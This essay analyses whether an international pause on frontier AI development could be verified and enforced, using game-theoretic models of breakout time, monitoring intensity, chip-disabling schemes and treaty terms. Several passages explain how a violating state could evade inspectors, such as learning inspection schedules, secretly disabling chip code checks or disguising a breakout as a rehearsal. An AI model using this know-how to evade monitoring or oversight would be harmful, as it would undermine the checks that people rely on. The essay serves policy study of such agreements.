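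The result changes when Gan replaces these risks with those from the takeoff model, in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The stake recovered is then only 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost of 0.6 even before counting any added risk. The leader would therefore rather wait than respond to a breakout. The follower knows this, so it does not believe the leader's threat to respond, and no amount of monitoring will deter it. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of pause, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. On these assumptions, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

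In Gan's milder case, a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat is believable from the first day, but at this lower risk the two countries gain so little from pausing that they will hardly pay for monitoring. At the main example's monitoring cost, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Nobody knows what values the American and Chinese governments would put into this inequality, and Gan says that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control. The condition is still useful because it shows a tension in the case for a pause. A president who tells the public that a race would probably kill everyone gives a good reason to sign an agreement, but also gives Beijing a reason to doubt that the United States would resume AI development if China broke it. A government in that position needs a way to stop a violator without resuming development itself.

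### Disabling the violator's chips

Plan A's scheme for sending both countries back to their reserve chips is called mutually assured compute destruction. It would let each country disable the other's new data centres.

Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and recommended using both. In the first, engineers would design new American and Chinese chips to run only while they kept receiving codes from the other country. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, though Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy their chips first to prevent their capture. If Canada refused to take part, he thinks another country would accept in return for money or influence over AI.

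Putting the sites abroad is meant to avoid a war. Kokotajlo fears that Chinese missiles fired at data centres in Northern Virginia could easily start one. Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage, by cyberattack or missile, to deter a bid for AI dominance even without an agreement.

The codes could make the response very fast, but only if each code expired quickly. A chip that needs a new code every hour would stop within an hour of the codes being withheld, but one that needs a new code every month could keep running through a three-week breakout. The codes also work only if the violator has not secretly disabled the mechanism, a possibility Davidson raises in an essay for Forethought. Davidson adds that a violator might fly in troops to defend its data centres abroad, which could delay the response by days when there is no time to spare, and suggests banning each country's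 armed forces from the area around its own sites.

The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that each country would be placing its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. In the exchange that followed, 1a3orn gave examples of how a government might use its power to disable both countries' AI chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might gain by doing so if its economy depended less on the chips than America's did. China might also refuse the arrangement for fear that an unstable American president would disable them. 1a3orn also complains that the plan includes no procedure for settling disputes before a country disables the chips.

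Kokotajlo had already answered the complaint about procedures. He said the authors had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and considered even a loosely structured deal a significant improvement on the status quo. He addressed misuse more directly in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said the planners wanted the destruction to cause such heavy losses that a government would use it only as a last resort, since it would have to expect retaliation. He also accepted that an unrelated conflict, such as a war over Taiwan, could end the agreement, in which case he would want both countries' new chips gone.

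High economic costs are a reasonable safeguard against casual misuse, though a weak one if the two economies depend on chips to very different degrees. They also make the power to disable chips harder to use when it is needed, which worries Davidson more than any other part of the plan. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking. In Plan A, the same fear would discourage the injured country from disabling the violator's chips, even though the agreement depends on its willingness to do so. The damage would also extend well beyond data centres, because the violator could quickly rebuild unless the injured country also destroyed chip factories and robots. By the late 2030s, the response might therefore wipe out most of the physical economy.

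China would have a further reason to hesitate. If it answered an American breakout by disabling both sides' new chips, the two countries would be left with reserves that matched their computing power before the deal. China would lose most of the ground it had gained since, and would face a rival that was ahead in AI and had regained its old advantage in hardware. A third strong country would also complicate the response. If Europe placed some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither the US nor China could stop a European breakout alone.

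*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledges Davidson's criticism and suggests exploring a version that limits mainly computing power rather than algorithms. With fewer new chips, there would be less to destroy, and the threat would be cheaper to carry out.

To avoid hesitation, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would cut the time to decide almost to zero, but it would also let a false alarm trigger a bombing. Suppose automatic checks produce 36 false alarms a year, as in the earlier example, and an independent second check wrongly confirms one in a thousand. The chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would still be about 30 per cent. It would be safer to let the automatic system withhold the codes for a day while officials examined the evidence, provided that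 the chips worked again once the codes resumed. A false alarm would then interrupt computing for a day, and people would still decide whether to destroy anything.

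## Comparing the times and setting the level of monitoring

Suppose inspectors need three months to establish that a country is breaking out. Its rival then takes one month to confirm the finding and decide what to do, and two more to restart its own research. The detection delay (D) and the response time (R) are three months each, so the rival's research restarts six months after the violation began. This timeline is optimistic but achievable. It assumes that inspectors are based at the declared data centres, their evidence is clear, and the rival kept its chips and researchers during the pause.

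The table compares the budget with the time a cheating follower needs to pass the paused leader in Gan's main example. I calculated the last column assuming that detection comes at a random time, after an average wait of three months.

| Cheating begins | Follower passes the leader after | Time to spare | Longest detection delay that still works | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
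| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 9.0 months | 95% |
| Month 12 | 8.61 months | 2.6 months | 5.6 months | 85% |
| Month 18 | 7.10 months | 1.1 months | 4.1 months | 75% |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | −0.3 months | 2.7 months | 60% |

The budget is met on average until shortly before month 23. But this is a weak standard, as the last column shows. At month 18 there is still a month to spare on average, yet a quarter of violations would be detected too late.

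The budget would fail sooner with other violators. A catch-up time of about eight months, which better fits China's computing power, leaves only two months to spare at the start and none by the end of the first year. For a leader's breakout, the budget fails at about month 15 if 12 months' worth of progress is decisive, and on the first day if six months' worth is.

These comparisons also treat the breakout time as known. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends a pause with an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the true time is at least one year. It prefers aiming for three years and getting one to aiming for one year and getting four months. In both examples, the estimate is three times the true time. With the same margin, a six-month budget would need an estimated breakout time of 18 months, and no follower in Gan's examples takes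 that long. The essay measures the time to self-improving AI or AI that enables biological attacks, rather than to a decisive lead, but the case for a margin is the same.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

A government can also ask the less demanding question of how likely detection must be before its rival decides that cheating isn't worthwhile. Gan answers this with a game between a leader and a follower. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity (m). If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. A country that learns of a violation within the response window can restart, which turns the breakout into a race.

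The table uses the values from the earlier test of whether restarting is worthwhile, plus a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause. Each calculation adds the value of survival (1) to the value of the country's share of strategic control (4 for full control), multiplies the sum by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then subtracts the cost of developing AI or pausing.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
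|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing. If its rival pauses, advancing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5, and if its rival advances, 1.0 rather than 0.6. Both therefore race, although both would prefer a joint pause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always becomes less secure. It concludes that competitors will cut safety to the minimum. That conclusion holds when rivals act separately, while Gan asks whether monitoring can change their choice.

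With monitoring, a violator gets 3.2 if it escapes detection during the response window and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. As before, the chance of escape over a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and dividing by 2.2 shows that the chance of escape must be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. The monitoring intensity must therefore satisfy

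m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

ξ measures the temptation to break out. It compares what a country gains over a race by breaking out unanswered (2.2) with what it gains over a race by complying (1.5). With a 12-month window, ξ gives the rate of 0.0319 findings a month from the earlier detection example. This low rate is enough to deter a violation because, compared with complying, a violator gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

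### What both sides would pay for

The burden of monitoring also has to be small enough for both countries to accept. In the main example, monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The intensity needed for deterrence reaches this limit when the response window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

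| Month of the pause | Follower's response window | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The response window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date the agreement works. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0.

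The critical window is close to the six months in the worked budget, but the budget also includes time to respond. The window covers only the time available for detection, because the main example assumes that a country can restart instantly. If deciding and restarting take three months, as in the budget, the follower's catch-up time must be at least 9.89 months. By Gan's figures, the agreement would then work only until about month 7.

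The next table gives the last workable date for different monitoring costs and restart times.

| Cost of monitoring | Instant restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main example's | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the main example's | Never works | Never works | Never works |

The calculation stops at month 31.8, because a breakout started later could not succeed before the 36-month pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the required catch-up time would be 13.79 months even on the first day, but the follower needs only 12.

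Growth in computing power matters almost as much as the cost of monitoring. If chip stocks double every three months instead of every six, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Doubling the length of takeoff to 36 months, with the initial catch-up time still fixed at 12 months, moves the date only to month 19.1. Halving the cost of monitoring would give negotiators about 13 more months, while cutting the restart time from one month to zero would give them about four.

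### Deterrence and assurance

Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would still let 68 per cent of breakouts succeed. This may be acceptable if deterrence works, because then nobody cheats. But a government can only guess how much its rival values control. Suppose it sets monitoring at the deterrence level for a rival that values control at 4, but the rival values it at 5. By the same formulas, complying is worth 2.95 to the rival and cheating is worth 3.14 on average, so the rival cheats and probably succeeds.

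A government that wants assurance should instead ask how likely it is to catch a rival that cheats. Catching 90 per cent of violations within 12 months takes 0.19 findings a month, about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country in the example would pay for. Even if both paid the most they were willing to, a breakout would succeed 51 per cent of the time at the start of the pause and 62 per cent of the time after a year. Monitoring would have to become about 70 per cent cheaper for them to afford assurance as well as deterrence.

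The two standards also give different results for different kinds of breakout. The table uses Gan's payoffs throughout and allows three months for the response.

| Breakout | Breakout time | Findings per month needed to deter | Findings per month needed to catch 90% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, declared chips, start of the pause | 12 months | 0.043 | 0.26 |
| Follower, declared chips, after two years | 5.74 months | 0.14 | 0.84 |
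| Leader, declared chips, after two years (12 months' progress is decisive) | 3.86 months | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Hidden project with no outside help | 14 years | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Hidden project using outside algorithms | About 4 years | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Hidden project that finishes on declared chips | 3 weeks at the declared sites | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Outsiders discovered secret nuclear sites at a rate of roughly 0.023 a month. That rate would meet both standards for an isolated hidden project but only the deterrence standard for a four-year one. It falls far short of either standard for a breakout with declared chips, so monitoring at declared sites has to be much faster than traditional intelligence. In the last row, the response alone takes longer than the part of the breakout that inspectors at declared sites could see, so the other side would have to find the hidden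 project before it moved or respond much faster.

Assurance matters most when neither side wants to cheat. In the low-trust assurance game that Baker describes, a country prefers complying to a successful breakout, so ξ is zero or negative and no monitoring is needed under the deterrence formula. But the other country can't see that preference, so monitoring would still help reassure it.

A government should therefore treat the deterrence level as a minimum and decide separately how high a risk of a successful breakout it could tolerate. It might accept a fairly high chance of missing a breakout that would leave it only slightly behind. If a breakout would make it lose its position permanently, a 68 per cent chance of missing one is indefensible, and even 10 per cent may be too high.

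### Leaders, followers and equals

In the main example, the follower depends heavily on the leader's ideas. When the two countries are more alike, the response window is usually shorter and the agreement works for less time. These figures from Gan are based on the main example's monitoring cost and an assumed instant restart.

| Countries | Window at the start | Window after two years | Last workable date |
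|---|---|---|---|
| Main example: follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace | 12.0 months | 5.74 months | Month 18.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% | 9.1 months | 3.55 months | Month 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42% | 7.6 months | 2.60 months | Month 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | 4.4 months | 1.22 months | Never works |
| Equals; a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | 1.71 months | Never works |
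| Equals; a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 months | 2.72 months | Month 5.7 |
| Equals; a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 3.86 months | Month 12.4 |
| Equals; only completing the takeoff is decisive | 18.0 months | 6.52 months | Month 22.8 |

China falls between the followers in the second and third rows, so the agreement would stop working between months 2.5 and 8. Adding three months for the response would make the agreement unworkable from the start, because both followers catch up in less than the required 9.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make it workable again, but only until between about months 4 and 10.

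A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start as the follower in the main example. Neither side would pay for that much monitoring at the main example's cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, shorter than the 4.4 months this follower needs, so the agreement could at least begin.

The leader's head start can partly make up for a follower's computing power. If the follower copies nothing, the agreement can begin only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with as many chips as the leader, 7.3 months behind with half as many, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter as many.

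For equals, the result depends on Δ, the number of months of full-speed progress that makes a lead decisive. With γ at 0.0578 as before, the last workable date is

(1/γ) ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

If Δ is 12, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.489, which gives month 12.4. If Δ is 6, the agreement can't begin, because the six-month window on the first day is already shorter than the critical window. A government that considers a six-month lead decisive would therefore need cheaper monitoring or an agreement worth more to both sides before it could rely on a pause between equals.

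The main example's date also assumes that a cheating leader always needs 12 months to break out. If that time shrinks as the leader's chips accumulate, and 12 months of progress is decisive, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The follower remains the harder case only if the leader needs at least 15.5 months of progress before its lead is decisive.

How long the agreement works also depends on how well the follower expects to do in a race. Suppose it expects 45 per cent of strategic control instead of half. Complying is then worth 2.32 to it and racing 0.88, while an unanswered breakout is still worth 3.2, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to accept monitoring. The critical window grows to 8.94 months and the last workable date falls to month 10.8. That date falls to month 2.9 if the follower expects only 40 per cent, and rises to month 25.7 if it expects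 55 per cent. A rival that expects to do badly in a race therefore has less reason to keep the agreement, even though the leader may think this strengthens its own bargaining position.

### How far to rely on the dates

The results are sensitive to Gan's illustrative payoffs. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, an unanswered breakout would be worth no more than complying, and deterrence would need no monitoring. If control were worth 8, the critical window would be 8.9 months and the agreement would stop working at about month 11. The monitoring cost of 27 is in the same invented units, so nobody can compare it with an inspection budget in dollars.

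That cost also leaves out the secrets that inspectors learn, which may be the biggest drawback of monitoring. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. If the United States feared losing its best algorithms to inspectors, it might refuse even cheap monitoring.

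In the game, findings are never false or disputed, and they arrive at random. In practice, a violator can learn an inspector's habits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period while the other side counts them. If an agreement allowed four visits a year and inspectors had used them all by August, a violator could work undisturbed until January. Four visits a year therefore give a steady monthly chance of detection only if the violator can never tell whether another visit is coming.

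The game also covers only one round of decisions, so a violator can't stop halfway and the countries can't renegotiate after a finding. It leaves out the risk of catastrophe during the breakout and the lower value of distant losses, both of which would raise the level of monitoring needed. Repeated renewals might help, since a country that cheats could lose the benefits of future agreements. Even when keeping the agreement is a stable outcome, racing is too, because each country will cheat if it expects the other to.

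The dates come from one author's model and shouldn't go into a treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is more dependable. Changing the payoffs changes the date at which the agreement fails, but Gan shows that the follower's catch-up time still approaches zero as chips accumulate.

### Where other models agree and differ

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model in which an agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race is worth V. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first violator wins it, the agreement is stable when

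V(1 − p)q < 1

In their example, V is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, so cheating is worthwhile only if the first violator has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think monitoring could plausibly keep the chance below that level.

Gan's deterrence level would fail this test. At that level, a violator has a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection. If it wins whenever it escapes and has an even chance otherwise, its chance of winning is 84 per cent. Lowering that to 74 per cent over a 12-month window would take about 0.061 findings a month, nearly twice Gan's deterrence level and slightly more than the countries in the main example would pay for. The requirement may be higher still, because Aarne and Petrie treat losing a race as no better than a catastrophe, which they acknowledge makes cheating look less tempting than it may be.

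The same test applies to joining an agreement. If the leading country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, then with V at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader would refuse to join. It would accept if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, or if the follower offered enough concessions.

One disagreement is about what happens when AI is very dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves ahead of safety research, and each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

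Let λ be the risk of disaster per unit of time once a firm is ahead of safety research, and assume it is constant. Safety research advances at speed g, and a firm's top speed is 1. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. There are then three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race however quickly they can observe each other.
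- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they can hold back together only if the delay is short enough.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can hold back however long the delay is.

The middle case resembles Gan's game, since a longer delay lets a violator build a larger lead before its rival reacts. But when the risk is high, Fudenberg and Koh find that monitoring becomes unnecessary, whereas Gan finds that it can become useless because the injured country no longer dares to restart. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model one racing firm creates as much risk as two, so a violator can't make racing safer by doing it alone. In Gan's game a second programme adds to the danger, so breaking out can still be attractive when the rival has no incentive to respond. If governments think one reckless programme is nearly as dangerous as two, they need less monitoring than Gan's game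 implies.

Monitoring may also have to show that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, both may race forever, even though they would have stopped if each could see the other clearly. But faster news doesn't always help. When the firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, it can encourage each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when the news is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore delay the start of a pause if one country has to stop before the other.

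Sabotage may also become a less reliable way for a country to shorten its response time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a system in which countries deter AI races by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It warns that better surveillance and stronger cyber defences could, over time, make covert sabotage impractical and leave only missile attacks as a threat.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses signalling games in which a country about to gain a decisive advantage tries to show that it would not use that advantage against its rival's sovereignty, so that the rival has less reason to attack first. If the rival believed the signal, it would have less to fear from missing a breakout and could accept less monitoring. But by Gan's reasoning, it would also have less reason to restart after detecting a breakout, so a false signal of restraint could help a violator.

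## Writing terms that give more warning

Negotiators cannot choose takeoff speed, but the terms they write affect how long a breakout takes, how soon the other side notices and how quickly it can respond. The terms can also make cheating less attractive by making the agreement worth more to both countries.

### Terms that lengthen breakout time

Limiting the growth of declared chips probably gives the most warning. In Gan's main example, each country's chips can double every six months during a pause. The table changes only that growth rate and shows how many months a leader or an equal would need to make 12 months' worth of full-speed progress.

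| Chips double every | Breakout at the start | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 14.0 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 24 months | 15.5 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Never | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

A freeze stops the breakout time from shrinking, as long as the violator cannot quickly get more chips once it starts to cheat. It would be fairly easy to enforce because few factories and companies matter, and Astral Codex Ten points out that they are all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on those two. People would lose the AI services they would have run on the missing chips. The main risk is that companies would look for better algorithms instead, which is why Plan A lets the number of chips grow. A freeze on declared chips also does nothing about a hidden project, whose chips would become a larger share of the total.

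Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI models, and it relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

The proposed agreement would restrict research because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, which weakens any fixed limit on training. At that pace, an unmonitored run of just under 10²² FLOP would, after 4.2 years, match what a run at the agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP limit can achieve today. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but after 4.2 years of algorithmic progress they could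 reach the same capability in 18 days.

Research restrictions therefore matter most against hidden projects. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors could interview them and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The drawbacks are lost discoveries and government surveillance of scientists. The restrictions would probably fail once AI could do the research, because there would be fewer people to interview, which is a good reason to sign such an agreement early. Scher and colleagues add that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

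Protecting model weights addresses both routes, because it keeps a hidden project from starting with a stolen model and slows a follower that relies on the leader's work. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it only to 13.5. IFP recommends that American agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. The leader can protect its weights without a treaty, but strict security would slow its researchers and would not stop a government from copying its own companies' models.

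### Waiting before a new model does research

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed limiting the feedback loop by having companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The shorter wait suggests that a company feels able to do little while its competitors are not bound.

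Even a 60-day wait would not slow takeoff much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

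The same figures give a rough idea of how tempting it would be to cheat. If two countries were otherwise equal, one that ignored a 60-day rule throughout takeoff would gain about four months on one that obeyed it. That lead might not matter much in a three-year takeoff, but it could be decisive in a nine-month one.

A waiting period can also backfire if only one country adopts it. Gan tests a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers must use a model that is some months old. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent if the leader is the only developer, but raises the global chance from 80 to 87 per cent if a follower is racing. The global chance rises because the rule slows the leader late in takeoff and lets the follower draw close when AI is most dangerous. The shortest catch-up time also falls from 9.9 months to 3.9, so the leader would have much less warning.

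In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes the wait for American legislation. He supports coordination with China on safety but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Gan's result supports Lifland on this point, at least for rules that slow the leader near the end.

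A treaty could adapt a rule that *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) drafts for domestic law. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor, and could then use the model only for safety tests until a waiting period ended. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could release a model early in an emergency. Between rivals, the register may be more useful than the delay, because it would give inspectors a dated list of strong models. A data centre running an unlisted one would be breaking the rules, whatever the operator said the model was for. But a developer could avoid registering a model by claiming that it was no better than the last one, and a hidden project would not register anything.

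### Terms that shorten detection

Devices attached to declared chips give the fastest reports, and the parties could require them to report continuously. This looks cheap. 80,000 Hours cites Plan A's estimate of single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors living at the sites would back up the devices and could start before they were ready. A host government can always expel the inspectors, so the treaty should treat expulsion as a violation in itself.

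Unlike those two measures, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents helps against a hidden project, because inspectors who find a larger unregistered cluster do not have to prove what it was computing. However, universities and small companies would lose their own clusters, and a violator might still spread its chips over many small sites.

If chips keep accumulating, the deadline for detection has to get earlier too. The table gives the latest date at which a finding would still be useful against a China-like follower, one whose own research runs at 27 to 42 per cent of the leader's pace in Gan's model.

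| Cheating begins | Deadline if the response takes 3 months | Deadline if it takes 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 4.6–6.1 months | 6.1–7.6 months |
| After one year | 1.6–2.9 months | 3.1–4.4 months |
| After two years | 0.6 months at best | 1.1–2.1 months |

It would be better to tie the deadline to the measured stock of chips than to the calendar, because more chips make a breakout faster. The treaty should also specify what happens if inspectors cannot meet the deadline. A simple rule would be that neither country may install more chips until inspectors can meet it.

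The parties then need to test whether the inspectors are fast enough without waiting for real violations. They could stage mock violations, in which an operator secretly moves chips to an undeclared job and the inspectors try to notice. They would need many of these trials, because even if inspectors caught ten out of ten in time, the parties could be 95 per cent confident only that the true detection rate was above 74 per cent. Showing that it was above 90 per cent would take 29 successes in a row. Operators on each side would also learn from the trials which tricks nearly worked.

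### Terms that shorten the response

Governments lose much of their response time arguing about what a finding means. The parties can have some of that argument beforehand by listing events that count as serious breaches, such as an unregistered cluster, a refusal to admit inspectors within two days, or more than an agreed number of unexplained chip-hours. Each event would give the injured country a specific right, up to suspending its own obligations immediately. This works for both routes. However, it leaves each government less free to overlook an embarrassing incident, and a careful violator would stay just short of every listed breach. Leaders may also hesitate even when the treaty plainly allows them to act.

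A country can shorten the rest of the response by keeping its staff, software and chips ready and by practising a restart. Once a year, for example, it could switch a data centre from serving customers to research, begin a training run with an old model, and stop before the run reached the limit. The exercise would measure the restart time, which is otherwise a guess, and show the rival that the threat to restart is real.

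Practising a restart is also practising a breakout. Gan's breakout times already assume a violator that resumes research at full speed on its first day, so a government using them has allowed for a rival that is ready. The more serious danger is that a rehearsal would look exactly like the start of a violation. Each party would have to announce its rehearsals in advance and let the other side's inspectors watch, and a dishonest government might still use one as cover for the first weeks of a breakout.

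### Making the agreement worth more

The terms so far make cheating harder. Gan also proposes reducing the temptation to cheat by having both countries commit to the same amount of safety research while they comply, with inspectors verifying it.

In the takeoff model, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learns as fast as the leader, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month joint pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies this cut to the game, where the assumed chance of catastrophe under a joint pause falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The value of complying rises only from 2.5 to 2.6, but this reduces the extra gain of a successful breakout over compliance and leads both countries to pay for more monitoring. The critical window, the shortest response window at which the agreement still works, falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.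 The last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

Checking the research would also make monitoring more expensive. The term still helps if the increase is no more than 27 per cent, but above that the agreement would end sooner than it would without the term.

The calculation relies on Gan's strong assumption that the extra safety applies only while both countries comply, and that a follower that breaks out goes back to its old, less careful programme. But researchers do not forget what they have learned. If the research cut the chance of catastrophe by the same third in every case, including a breakout and a race, complying would still be worth 2.6 by Gan's formulas, but a successful breakout would rise from 3.2 to 3.5 and a race from 1.0 to 1.4. The critical window would then be 12.6 months, longer than the 12 months a follower needs on the first day, so the agreement could not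 begin.

This means that 25.5 is close to the best case, though safety research still makes everyone safer in all three cases. The term would help the agreement most if the work were useful mainly during cooperation, such as joint evaluation of each other's models. The term could also fail because much research on controlling AI makes AI more useful too, so a country could pursue banned research under the heading of safety.

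### Inspection also reveals secrets

Most of these terms require each country to let its main rival look inside its data centres, which raises the problem that, according to Coe and Vaynman, makes arms control rare. As Daley summarises their account, the access that lets a state check its adversary's compliance may also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and safe for the inspected side. Often no such level exists, especially when satellites and other outside methods are not enough and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

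Inspecting a frontier data centre could reveal more than whether a training run stayed below a limit. To check the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. From the answers, they could work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites serve the armed forces, and how its best laboratory organises its work.

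In Gan's main example, the monitoring cost is 27, not counting the value of leaked secrets, and the agreement cannot begin if that cost rises above 47. Each government would therefore refuse to sign if it valued the secrets it lost at three-quarters of what it spent on inspection. Leaks would also affect the timing test directly, because inspections can shorten the breakout time as well as the detection delay. In Gan's simpler model, if inspections made ideas spread a tenth faster, the follower would catch up about 0.6 months sooner.

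Daley argues that technology that lets inspectors learn more from less data can make this problem worse. Software that finds a forbidden training run in power and network data can also find other things there. Even a bare list of registered models, like the one annawang proposes, would show how often a laboratory finishes a new model. The rival can also store the data and analyse them again in five years with much better AI. A government that worries about this will assume the worst and hand over less. The other side then has more doubts about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government more worried.

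Domestic politics adds to the pressure. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it worked depended on geology, construction and many other things. Opponents assumed the conditions that most favoured cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of an AI agreement will be able to make the same argument about hidden chips.

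Daley's main answer is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should receive the result of a narrow check, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, through a channel that technically separates it from all other information. The inspected country should be able to check what left the building and how long the other side kept it. Cryptographic methods can do this in some cases. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown the approach would work for a whole agreement against a determined state.

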